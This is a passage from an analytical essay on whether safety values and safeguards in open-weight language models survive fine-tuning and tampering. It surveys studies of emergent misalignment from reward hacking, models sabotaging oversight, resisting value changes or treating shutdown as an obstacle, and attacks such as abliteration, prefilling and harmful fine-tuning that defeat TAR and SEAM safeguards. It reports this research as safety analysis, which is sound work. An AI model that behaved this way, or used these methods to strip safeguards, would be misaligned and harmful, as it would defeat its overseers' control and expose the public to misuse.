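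Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute describe Anthropic's procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic first gave its models knowledge of some possible hacks, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents about them, such as fake news articles. It then trained the models on coding tasks in production environments, the kind it uses for its products. Models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. The setup was partly artificial because the researchers planted the knowledge, but descriptions of reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data without anyone planting them.

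Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's weights and training environments are private. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt it with open tools and four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from gpt-oss. All four learned to reward hack under most settings, even when the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The worst run they list averaged 14.8% across six tests, mostly because it scored 71% on one of them. Several other runs averaged 4% to 6%, and in one setting gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned.

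OpenAI's results were mixed too. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer pattern, in which misalignment rose when a model began to hack, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present the hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. As in the security-course control, the same conduct seems to do less damage when the context makes it innocent. Training a model on documents until it affirmed that hacking is compatible with good behaviour did not protect it in the same way. However, Schreiber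 and Goldstein note that after inoculation the unwanted behaviour can remain latent and return under the right prompt.

### How well the findings hold up

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced emergent misalignment, as expected. About 40 sound examples seemed to cure it in the second round, and the model appeared immune in the third. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the third round made the model misaligned again. They also looked for an abrupt change in the weights that an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment, and found no reliable connection. They concluded that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is.

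This is a serious reason for caution about claims of quick repair, such as Wang and colleagues' report that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o. But it does not show that the original misalignment came from answer length. Nadaf replies that the length mismatch was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated for their own experiment, not in the datasets of earlier studies. He seems to be right on the evidence so far, because controlling for length removed the apparent immunity but left the misalignment in place.

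The measurements are another source of doubt. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of this kind rest on vague concepts and fragile tests, and that regulators and developers need stronger evidence before basing decisions on such studies. Like refusal scores, misalignment rates depend on the judge, and they also vary with the cut-off. A loss of competence may also look like misalignment.

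Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items and scores eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out items about the fine-tuning topic and compares almost every bad dataset with a good one that uses the same prompts. The table gives the average shift over 13 fine-tuning datasets. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning made no difference, and a shift of 1 means the model became as bad as the scale allows. If a model deceived in half of cases before fine-tuning and in three quarters afterwards, the shift is 0.5.

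| Model | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

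Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The resulting rates tracked the overall shift well, with a correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Two models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, about four times what chance variation would produce. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of zero on the eight questions, although it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Gemma-4-31B looked nearly unaffected overall but became considerably more deceptive.

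The benchmark showed no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since the largest model in the benchmark has 70 billion weights and both of Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases had more than 200 billion. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is weak evidence that newer models resist the effect, because that model has an unusual design and low-rank adaptation left much of it unchanged. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so another run could change the ranking.

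The core finding holds despite these criticisms. Several groups have produced broad misalignment from narrow data in many models, and the matched good datasets in the benchmark caused almost none of it, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. But a little insecure code does not reliably make every model malicious. Models vary enormously in susceptibility, insecure code is one of the weaker triggers, and a misalignment rate measured on eight questions is a poor guide to what a model will do. Why narrow data generalises so broadly is still an open question.

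### Accidents among many holders and at a single custodian

Emergent misalignment can happen by accident. A clinic could cause it by fine-tuning a model on old records that contain many outdated recommendations, or a software firm could do so by using its own flawed code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. Part of this effect may be the general loss of safety training that harmless data can cause, but the result suggests that a well-meaning holder cannot rely on good data alone.

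Schreiber and Goldstein could have prevented misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared in their open-weight models by stopping the training earlier, and the models would still have learned at least 90% of the task. To do this, a holder has to know about the problem and test for misbehaviour outside the subject of the training.

More holders therefore mean more chances of an accident. If each fine-tuning run has a probability p of causing broad misalignment that nobody notices, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one such case in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in a thousand, for illustration, the probability would be about 1% for ten runs and about 63% for a thousand. Nobody has measured the real value of p, and it surely varies widely between models and holders.

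But this arithmetic covers only the number of accidents, not how much harm each one does. People seek out copies without refusals because they find them useful, but a model that unexpectedly tells customers to commit fraud is a faulty product, and its holder will normally want to get rid of it. The damage from one firm's mistake may stay within that firm, unless the model misbehaves too subtly for anyone to notice or somebody publishes the model.

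A custodian would run fewer training jobs and could examine each one more thoroughly. It could track features such as the toxic persona. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Holders of open weights could do the same tracking, though few have the expertise. But if a custodian's checks failed, the faulty model would reach all of its users at once. The reward-hacking study is relevant to this risk because the misalignment arose in a developer's own training environments. Incidents with hosted models are evidence of how well developers' checks work in practice.

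If a custodian sold fine-tuning as a service, its customers' data could cause emergent misalignment in its models, just as it could remove their refusals. Betley and colleagues first found the effect in GPT-4o, a hosted model, and Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause it deliberately with incorrect but innocent-looking training data.

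## What it would mean for values to survive in widely held weights

The experiments described so far mostly measured changes in behaviour, but the first premise of the argument for central custody is also about values. Whether the evidence supports that premise depends on what counts as a value and how many copies of the model must keep it.

### Habits, dispositions and values

A refusal habit is a tendency to decline requests that look a certain way. A disposition is broader and also affects responses that involve no refusal, as when a cautious model warns about a drug interaction or suggests a backup before it deletes files. Values, as defined earlier, hold even in situations that the training did not cover. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines them similarly, as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in a model's judgements across diverse contexts. No sharp line separates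 dispositions from values, but a value should also settle conflicts. A model that values honesty will stay accurate when a user wants flattery, while one that is only usually accurate may not.

A model that refuses any request containing the word "bomb" would turn away a historian asking about the bombing of Dresden but help someone who asks about explosives in other words. If fine-tuning removed this crude filter, it would be odd to say that the model had lost its concern for human life. Real models are less crude, but a test made up of plainly worded harmful requests cannot distinguish a keyword habit from a concern about harm, because both produce a refusal.

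A harder case is an altered copy that correctly explains why a plan would kill people and then helps with it. Something like this seems to happen in real models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one internal direction and refusal along another. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its assessment of the request. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their assessment of whether those instructions were harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of recognised harm grow stronger as a model gets further into a harmful answer.

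So fine-tuning can leave a model's knowledge of harm in place, but knowing about harm is different from valuing the people harmed. A chemist who knowingly sells poison to a murderer has the right beliefs about what it will do, but they don't affect his actions. By the definition above, the altered copy does not value human life, however well it can explain the danger. The surviving knowledge still makes the model easier to repair, because the repair only has to restore the link between recognizing harm and refusing, roughly as Chhabra and colleagues did.

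In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) produced models close to this case. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution, a written list of rules for its character that included avoiding harm and being honest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests in the form of maths problems. In 92% of the resulting harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. The rules still appeared in the reasoning but no longer determined the outcome. Their presence could reflect a weakened value or just leftover vocabulary from the constitution, and written reasoning is not a reliable record of what causes an answer.

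A model can have a value even if fine-tuning could easily remove it. If a surgeon could rewrite a person's brain so that she enjoyed cruelty, that wouldn't show that she isn't kind now. Likewise, whether a model has a value depends on how it behaves across situations before anyone alters it.

If surgery could give a person any values at all, its success would be no evidence about the values she had before. But if she stopped being honest after reading ten short stories, her friends would reasonably doubt that her honesty had ever gone very deep. Fine-tuning lies somewhere between these cases, because it changes the weights directly but uses examples to do it, sometimes very few. So the ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals are some evidence that its safety training was shallow.

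The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about values in general. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request stopped refusing but did not become broadly misaligned, so it probably lost mostly a habit of refusing. Emergent misalignment is closer to a loss of values, because it affects the model's behavior on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### How deep trained values go

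Guo and colleagues' work on unlearning refusals built on an earlier study of how answers begin, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which gave models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making such an opening more likely.

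The reverse also worked. When the researchers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully in 57.0% of cases. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, with the largest changes at the first few tokens. The model's refusals look much more like a habit than a value, since a person who objects to helping a burglar would still object if somebody else had written the first sentence of the instructions.

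Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model produced a harmful continuation 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. It was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, although its rate of harmful answers afterward was lower than the original model's in several cases.

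Later methods have extended safety training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, which made models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of their answer. *HARC* (2026) tied refusal to a model's recognition of harm, but the Llama-3.1-8B version returned to baseline behaviour after fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. An objection that lasts through a whole answer, or that depends on recognising harm, is closer to a value than a stock apology is, but it isn't necessarily harder to remove by fine-tuning.

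Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation of why so little training undoes so much. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent tasks. Under certain assumptions about the data, they derive that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If D₁ is the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller set used for safety training, then, up to a constant factor,

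loss of fit to D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × loss of fit to D₁.

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large, what the model learned in safety training would deteriorate on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. They use the term "elasticity" for the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

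In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster at first, before the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion weights) and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining. These results count against the idea that more of the same safety training will make it last.

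A second experiment is less convincing. Ji and colleagues saved snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and found that training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower error than the reverse. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one comparison), and the earlier snapshots' answers may have been easier to predict. All the models in the study were small, and the researchers lacked the resources to follow the effect through full pretraining and safety training.

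Elasticity could also favour good behaviour. If models drift back towards what pretraining taught them, a developer could put good conduct into the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The test questions described a situation and offered two actions, such as reporting a security hole or using it to copy the model's own weights to an outside server. The model trained without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. On the first set of questions, the rates were 34% and 9% after both models had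 received the same post-training and when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The models made good choices in situations that the documents did not cover, as one would expect if they had learned a value, although picking one of two printed options is a weak test of conduct. After further training on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models behaved about as they had before, and Tice and colleagues saw none of the return to pretrained behaviour that elasticity predicts. But when they trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of the models became broadly misaligned, and the good documents gave no consistent protection.

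Character training, which some developers use in post-training, aims to give a model a personality with apparent values and beliefs. For *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters and trained three small open-weight models on each character. The models learned first from a larger model that played the character, and then from 12,000 texts in which they described themselves or talked to themselves. To test whether this produced more than role-play, the researchers started a conversation with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue it. A classifier then predicted the character from the reply. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 when they were trained without the 12,000 texts.

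These tests applied pressure only within a conversation. Maiya and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about what a hostile holder of the weights could do. One of the 11 characters their method instilled was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. Anybody with the weights could use the same method to replace a good character with a bad one.

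Researchers who trained models to have a character and then trained against it got mixed results. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the models with a constitution answered 60% of the disguised requests harmfully after 60 training steps, against 82% for ordinary gpt-oss-20b. After 120 steps the rates were about equal. Harmful answers were delayed about as long in a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the delay did not come specifically from a value against harm. Lying, however, barely increased in the models with a constitution, compared with gpt-oss-20b.

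OpenAI researchers report more durable effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to rewarding traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to redirection. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. When both models were then fine-tuned to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its alignment worsened, but less than the baseline's. The researchers could not yet isolate the cause.

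None of these methods has produced good conduct that withstands someone determined to remove it. But some trained tendencies affect much more than refusals, and they weaken at different rates, so an altered copy may have lost one value and kept others.

### Survival in the file, in most copies and in every copy

The claim that a model's values survive release could mean that they survive in the file the developer published, in most copies in use, or in every copy anyone holds. They are almost certain to survive in the published file, since fine-tuning a copy does not change the original.

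Suppose a million people each hold a copy of a model, and one in 100,000 of them alters its values. Ten copies are then altered, and the other 99.999% keep the original values. This is a nearly perfect success if the concern is how the typical copy behaves, but a failure if the concern is that even one copy could be malicious.

Survival in every copy is a demanding standard. If the million holders in the example act independently, the chance that nobody alters the model is about 1 in 22,000. For a 95% chance that all million copies stay intact, each holder's probability of altering the model would have to be below roughly 1 in 20 million. That probability depends on people's motives as well as on how hard the alteration is, but technical obstacles don't yet come close to keeping it that low. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) put models with defences against harmful fine-tuning through 72 training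 runs, and every run left the model more harmful than it was at release.

Whether the values survive in most copies depends more on ordinary users than on saboteurs. Suppose that 50,000 of the million holders fine-tune the model for their work, and a fifth of them weaken its values without noticing. That makes 10,000 changed copies, a thousand times as many as the ten altered deliberately, though 99% of all copies are still intact. Counting copies can also mislead, because some have many more users than others. If one of the ten deliberately altered copies runs on a public service with 200,000 customers, and every other copy has a single user, about one user in six is using that altered copy.

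Which sense matters depends on the harm. Flattery, careless medical advice and prejudice in hiring cause damage across enormous numbers of ordinary conversations. The total harm is roughly the number of conversations times the average harm in each, so ten little-used copies hardly change it. Limiting harms like these depends mainly on how good the original values are and how well they withstand everyday fine-tuning.

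With a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, one successful attempt is enough to cause a disaster. The good conduct of the typical copy does little to prevent it, unless defenders use that copy. The risk depends mainly on whether a copy without its safeguards reaches someone with both the intention and the means to do damage. Few people have both, so ten altered copies do not mean ten disasters. Fraud and harassment fall in between, because the damage grows with the number of altered copies and the computing power behind them. That number can rise very quickly once a holder publishes an altered copy.

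The harm a model can do also depends on what it has lost. Removing its habit of refusal is enough for misuse, because a copy that answers questions about nerve agents is as useful to a poisoner as a malicious one, even if it is still honest, fair and considerate in every other respect. For a model to cause harm without anyone asking it to, it would have to lose its values more broadly.

### Durability and correction

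Values that no retraining can change would resist legitimate repair as well as the alterations that make some copies of a model dangerous. A developer may discover after release that its model discriminates against some group, or a hospital may want to undo accidental damage from its own fine-tuning. Researchers call a system corrigible if it remains open to correction, shutdown or modification. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, so a developer cannot assume that a model with good values will also be easy to correct.

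A model might be hard to correct because its weights respond poorly to retraining, or because it acts to prevent the change, for instance by deceiving its trainers. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains how such resistance could grow out of persistence, which an agent needs to finish a long task. An agent with too much persistence may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models' preferences were more opposed to future changes in their values, but cautioned that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

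Some evidence also suggests a trade-off between firmness and openness within conversations. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested models on 800 clinical questions. With one training method, a model accepted 98% of valid corrections but often gave up correct answers under pressure alone. With another, it held firm much better but accepted only 60% of valid corrections. Retraining a model is different from challenging it in conversation, so this is only an analogy.

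One reply is that a model could accept some changes and resist others. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to construct goals that allow updates requested through designated channels. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system uncertain about its goal has less reason to resist correction, because its current understanding of the goal might be wrong.

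These ideas suit hosted models better than open weights. They concern what a model does when someone tries to change it, but a person who holds the weights can ignore the designated channel and retrain the model directly. It is also unclear whose corrections would count as legitimate once a million people hold copies. In some of Tice and colleagues' test questions, the aligned choice is to let further training change the model's goals. A model that had fully learned to make that choice might not resist a malicious holder who posed as its developer.

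Another possibility is a model that is easier to improve than to corrupt. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted harmful prompts better than the baseline but could still be steered towards beneficial behaviour. If the same held for retraining, most of the tension would disappear. But somebody would have to decide which changes count as improvements, and people disagree about that. The developer's decision would bind every holder, including communities that want open weights because their views differ from the developer's.

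A developer can also repair a model by keeping a version that is easy to retrain, correcting it and releasing the result as a replacement. Durability then mainly harms holders, who cannot make repairs themselves, and anyone affected by the faulty copies that stay in circulation. Durability also does not have to be absolute. If retraining a model's values cost a million dollars, most saboteurs and most hospitals would give up.

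### What the first premise needs

The argument for central custody requires only a modest version of its first premise, that values or safeguards will not survive in every copy, and the evidence for this version is strong. The next step concerns the harm done by altered copies, which can occur even if the published file is intact and 99.999% of holders never modify it. An altered copy may have lost a value or only a habit of refusing, and the difference doesn't matter if the loss is enough to allow the harm.

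Some supporters of central custody may have a stronger claim in mind, that wide release would leave most people using AI systems whose values have decayed. The experiments don't establish this, because they don't measure how many holders fine-tune their models or how often this degrades the models' values.

The modest version is easier to defend because it is such a weak claim. It can be true even if only ten copies in a million have changed, in which case it gives almost no indication of how much harm to expect. The case for custody therefore depends heavily on the second premise, and on whether that premise holds for even a small number of altered copies.

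## Whether safeguards can be made to withstand fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but OpenAI had not designed those refusals to resist fine-tuning. Several research groups have since tried to build safeguards that do resist it. If they succeeded, the first premise of the argument for central custody would become much weaker.

No safeguard can be permanent against someone who holds the weights. With enough data and computing power, they can overwrite every weight, which amounts to training a new model. Tamper resistance is therefore the amount of effort a holder needs to undo a safeguard. Researchers usually count this effort in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples. Steps are a rough measure, since batches vary in size and a better method needs fewer steps. Undoing a safeguard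 also takes money, skill and access to suitable data.

A safeguard can be useful even if enough computation would remove it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that an attacker will not use a large fraction of the original pretraining computation to remove a safeguard, because with that much the attacker could train a model that never had one. In practice the limit may be much lower, because an attacker will use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards if someone else has published one.

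### What a fair test needs

A safeguard can resist one kind of tampering but fail completely against another. Tse and colleagues want developers to test against fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation, merging, steering (pushing the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it runs), distillation (training another model on the original model's answers) and inserting hidden triggers. They say current safeguards typically fail across this range. According to Casper and colleagues, few developers of frontier open-weight models report any such tests.

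Testers also have to adapt to the safeguard, because a real attacker whose first attempt fails will change the settings and try again. A test with one fixed setting can make a safeguard look strong just because that setting was a poor choice. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and type of tampering, and reported the most harmful result.

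Both the safeguard and the attack must also leave the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that replacing all the weights with random noise would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to its ability, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 59% to 18%. For their main results, they therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score by at most a tenth.

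### Training a model to resist retraining

Some methods start with a finished model and try to make its safeguards persist. The best known is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues developed. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for a few dozen steps. Next the developer measures how unsafe the attacked version has become, goes back to the weights from before the attack, and adjusts them so that the same kind of attack would achieve less. In the main experiments this cycle ran 750 times. If θ stands for the weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

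a × (average of U(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b × D(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, U measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and D measures how much ability the unattacked model has lost. The numbers a and b set the relative importance of U and D.

An earlier approach chose U to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. The model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead uses a U that rewards uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible answers. With this choice, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

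The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that measures dangerous expertise indirectly. They attacked each protected model in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%. LLMU, an older technique for making a model unlearn material, did best among the other methods.

| Subject of the WMDP questions | No safeguard | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Score on unrelated subjects, before and after adding TAR |
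|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, though in two of the three cases the model's score on unrelated subjects fell by about a sixth. The resistance varied when attackers used forms of fine-tuning that need less computation, or settings unlike those in the simulated attacks. Even in its developers' own tests, TAR was far better at suppressing specialist knowledge than at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to elicit them, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

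Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, chose a different aim. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker retrain the model but tries to make harmful retraining ruin it. To train a model on some examples, an algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which changes to the weights would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. SEAM calculates one gradient for harmful examples, g_harm, and another for ordinary ones, g_ordinary, and adjusts the model to minimise

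S(θ) = cos(g_harm, g_ordinary),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. If the developer gets it close to −1, every small step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

A fine-tuning attack of only a few steps might still damage the model too little to matter. SEAM therefore also pushes the model away from harmful answers in advance, so an attacker needs more steps and each extra step does more damage. A third part of the training trains the model to refuse, which helps keep it stable. According to Wang and colleagues, this puts an attacker in a "no-win situation", because light fine-tuning leaves the model safe and heavy fine-tuning makes it useless. They report that fine-tuning for legitimate tasks still works.

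If SEAM worked as intended, harmful fine-tuning would leave a copy that barely functions. The model's values would not survive, but the copy could do little harm. Since central custody is meant to prevent harm from altered copies, a safeguard that destroys the model may serve that purpose as well as one that preserves its values.

### What independent tests found

Four months after the TAR paper appeared, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined recent methods meant to withstand fine-tuning. Several case studies showed that such methods are very hard even to evaluate, and that a test can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. The paper advises developers to limit their claims to precisely described attacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did not use TAR as a comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because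 Qi's group and another team had found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that studies of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result confirmed by other researchers is only several hundred. This gap could arise without dishonesty, because developers naturally test against the attacks they thought of while designing the method, and later testers may think of others.

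In TamperBench, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied. Five of the models had special defences, including TAR. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while largely preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

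The researchers then applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only a small share of harmful examples. Against this attack, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this might protect holders of the weights who accidentally train on some harmful data, or a company that sells fine-tuning and screens what customers upload, but they would not stop a determined person who has the weights.

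Most of the models in TamperBench had 8 billion weights or fewer. In preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, harmful fine-tuning worked about as well or better, so size alone offers no protection in that range. Nobody has shown how the defences would perform on a frontier model.

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested them against abliteration and supplying the opening words of an answer, two well-known methods that involve no further training. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer before and after abliteration, on three lists of harmful requests.

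| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The simple methods raised the rate of harmful answers to between 16% and 96% across all the protected models in the study, including smaller ones. Before that, the rate was below 10% in nearly every case. SEAM's trap works only when somebody trains the model, so it did little against a method that needs no training. TAR held up better, but it is hard to say how much better, because the paper gives two figures for abliteration of the TAR model on HarmBench, 33% in the main results and 77% in a later test.

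Some features of the study may make the attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if the model answered it under any version, whereas an altered copy would contain only one. Ten versions selected in advance still reached 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained the protected models themselves, on data that SEAM's developers had not used, and the originals might have done better. Still, abliteration is now so common that a safeguard for published weights has to withstand it.

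Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks used in a model's training, which reduced the success of the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Developers can keep adding known attacks to training. But once the weights are published, an attacker can choose a method after seeing the safeguard, and the developer can no longer strengthen the safeguard in those weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

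Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge a model refuses to share is still in its weights. If a model never learned how to enhance a virus, removing its refusals would not give an attacker that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

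Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist terms. In the main part of pretraining, the researchers removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. For a shorter final stage, they made two versions. In one they again removed every flagged document, and in the other they kept those that a small language model, trained on documents labelled by experts, classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

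The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore also used a subset of questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone, and a version in which the model did not see the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general tests, they performed about as well as an unfiltered model.

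The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the earlier methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the dangerous knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. A university that fine-tuned a filtered model for its own work would therefore be unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

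The attacks were still small in absolute terms, though. They used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on the cost of restoring the knowledge in a small model, and the true cost could be slightly or much higher. An attacker would also need a suitable collection of texts, and the researchers did not release the documents they had filtered out.

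The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the combinations of safeguards they tried resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model. This limits the danger when a single passage contains the answer, but probably limits it less when someone needs to combine many sources.

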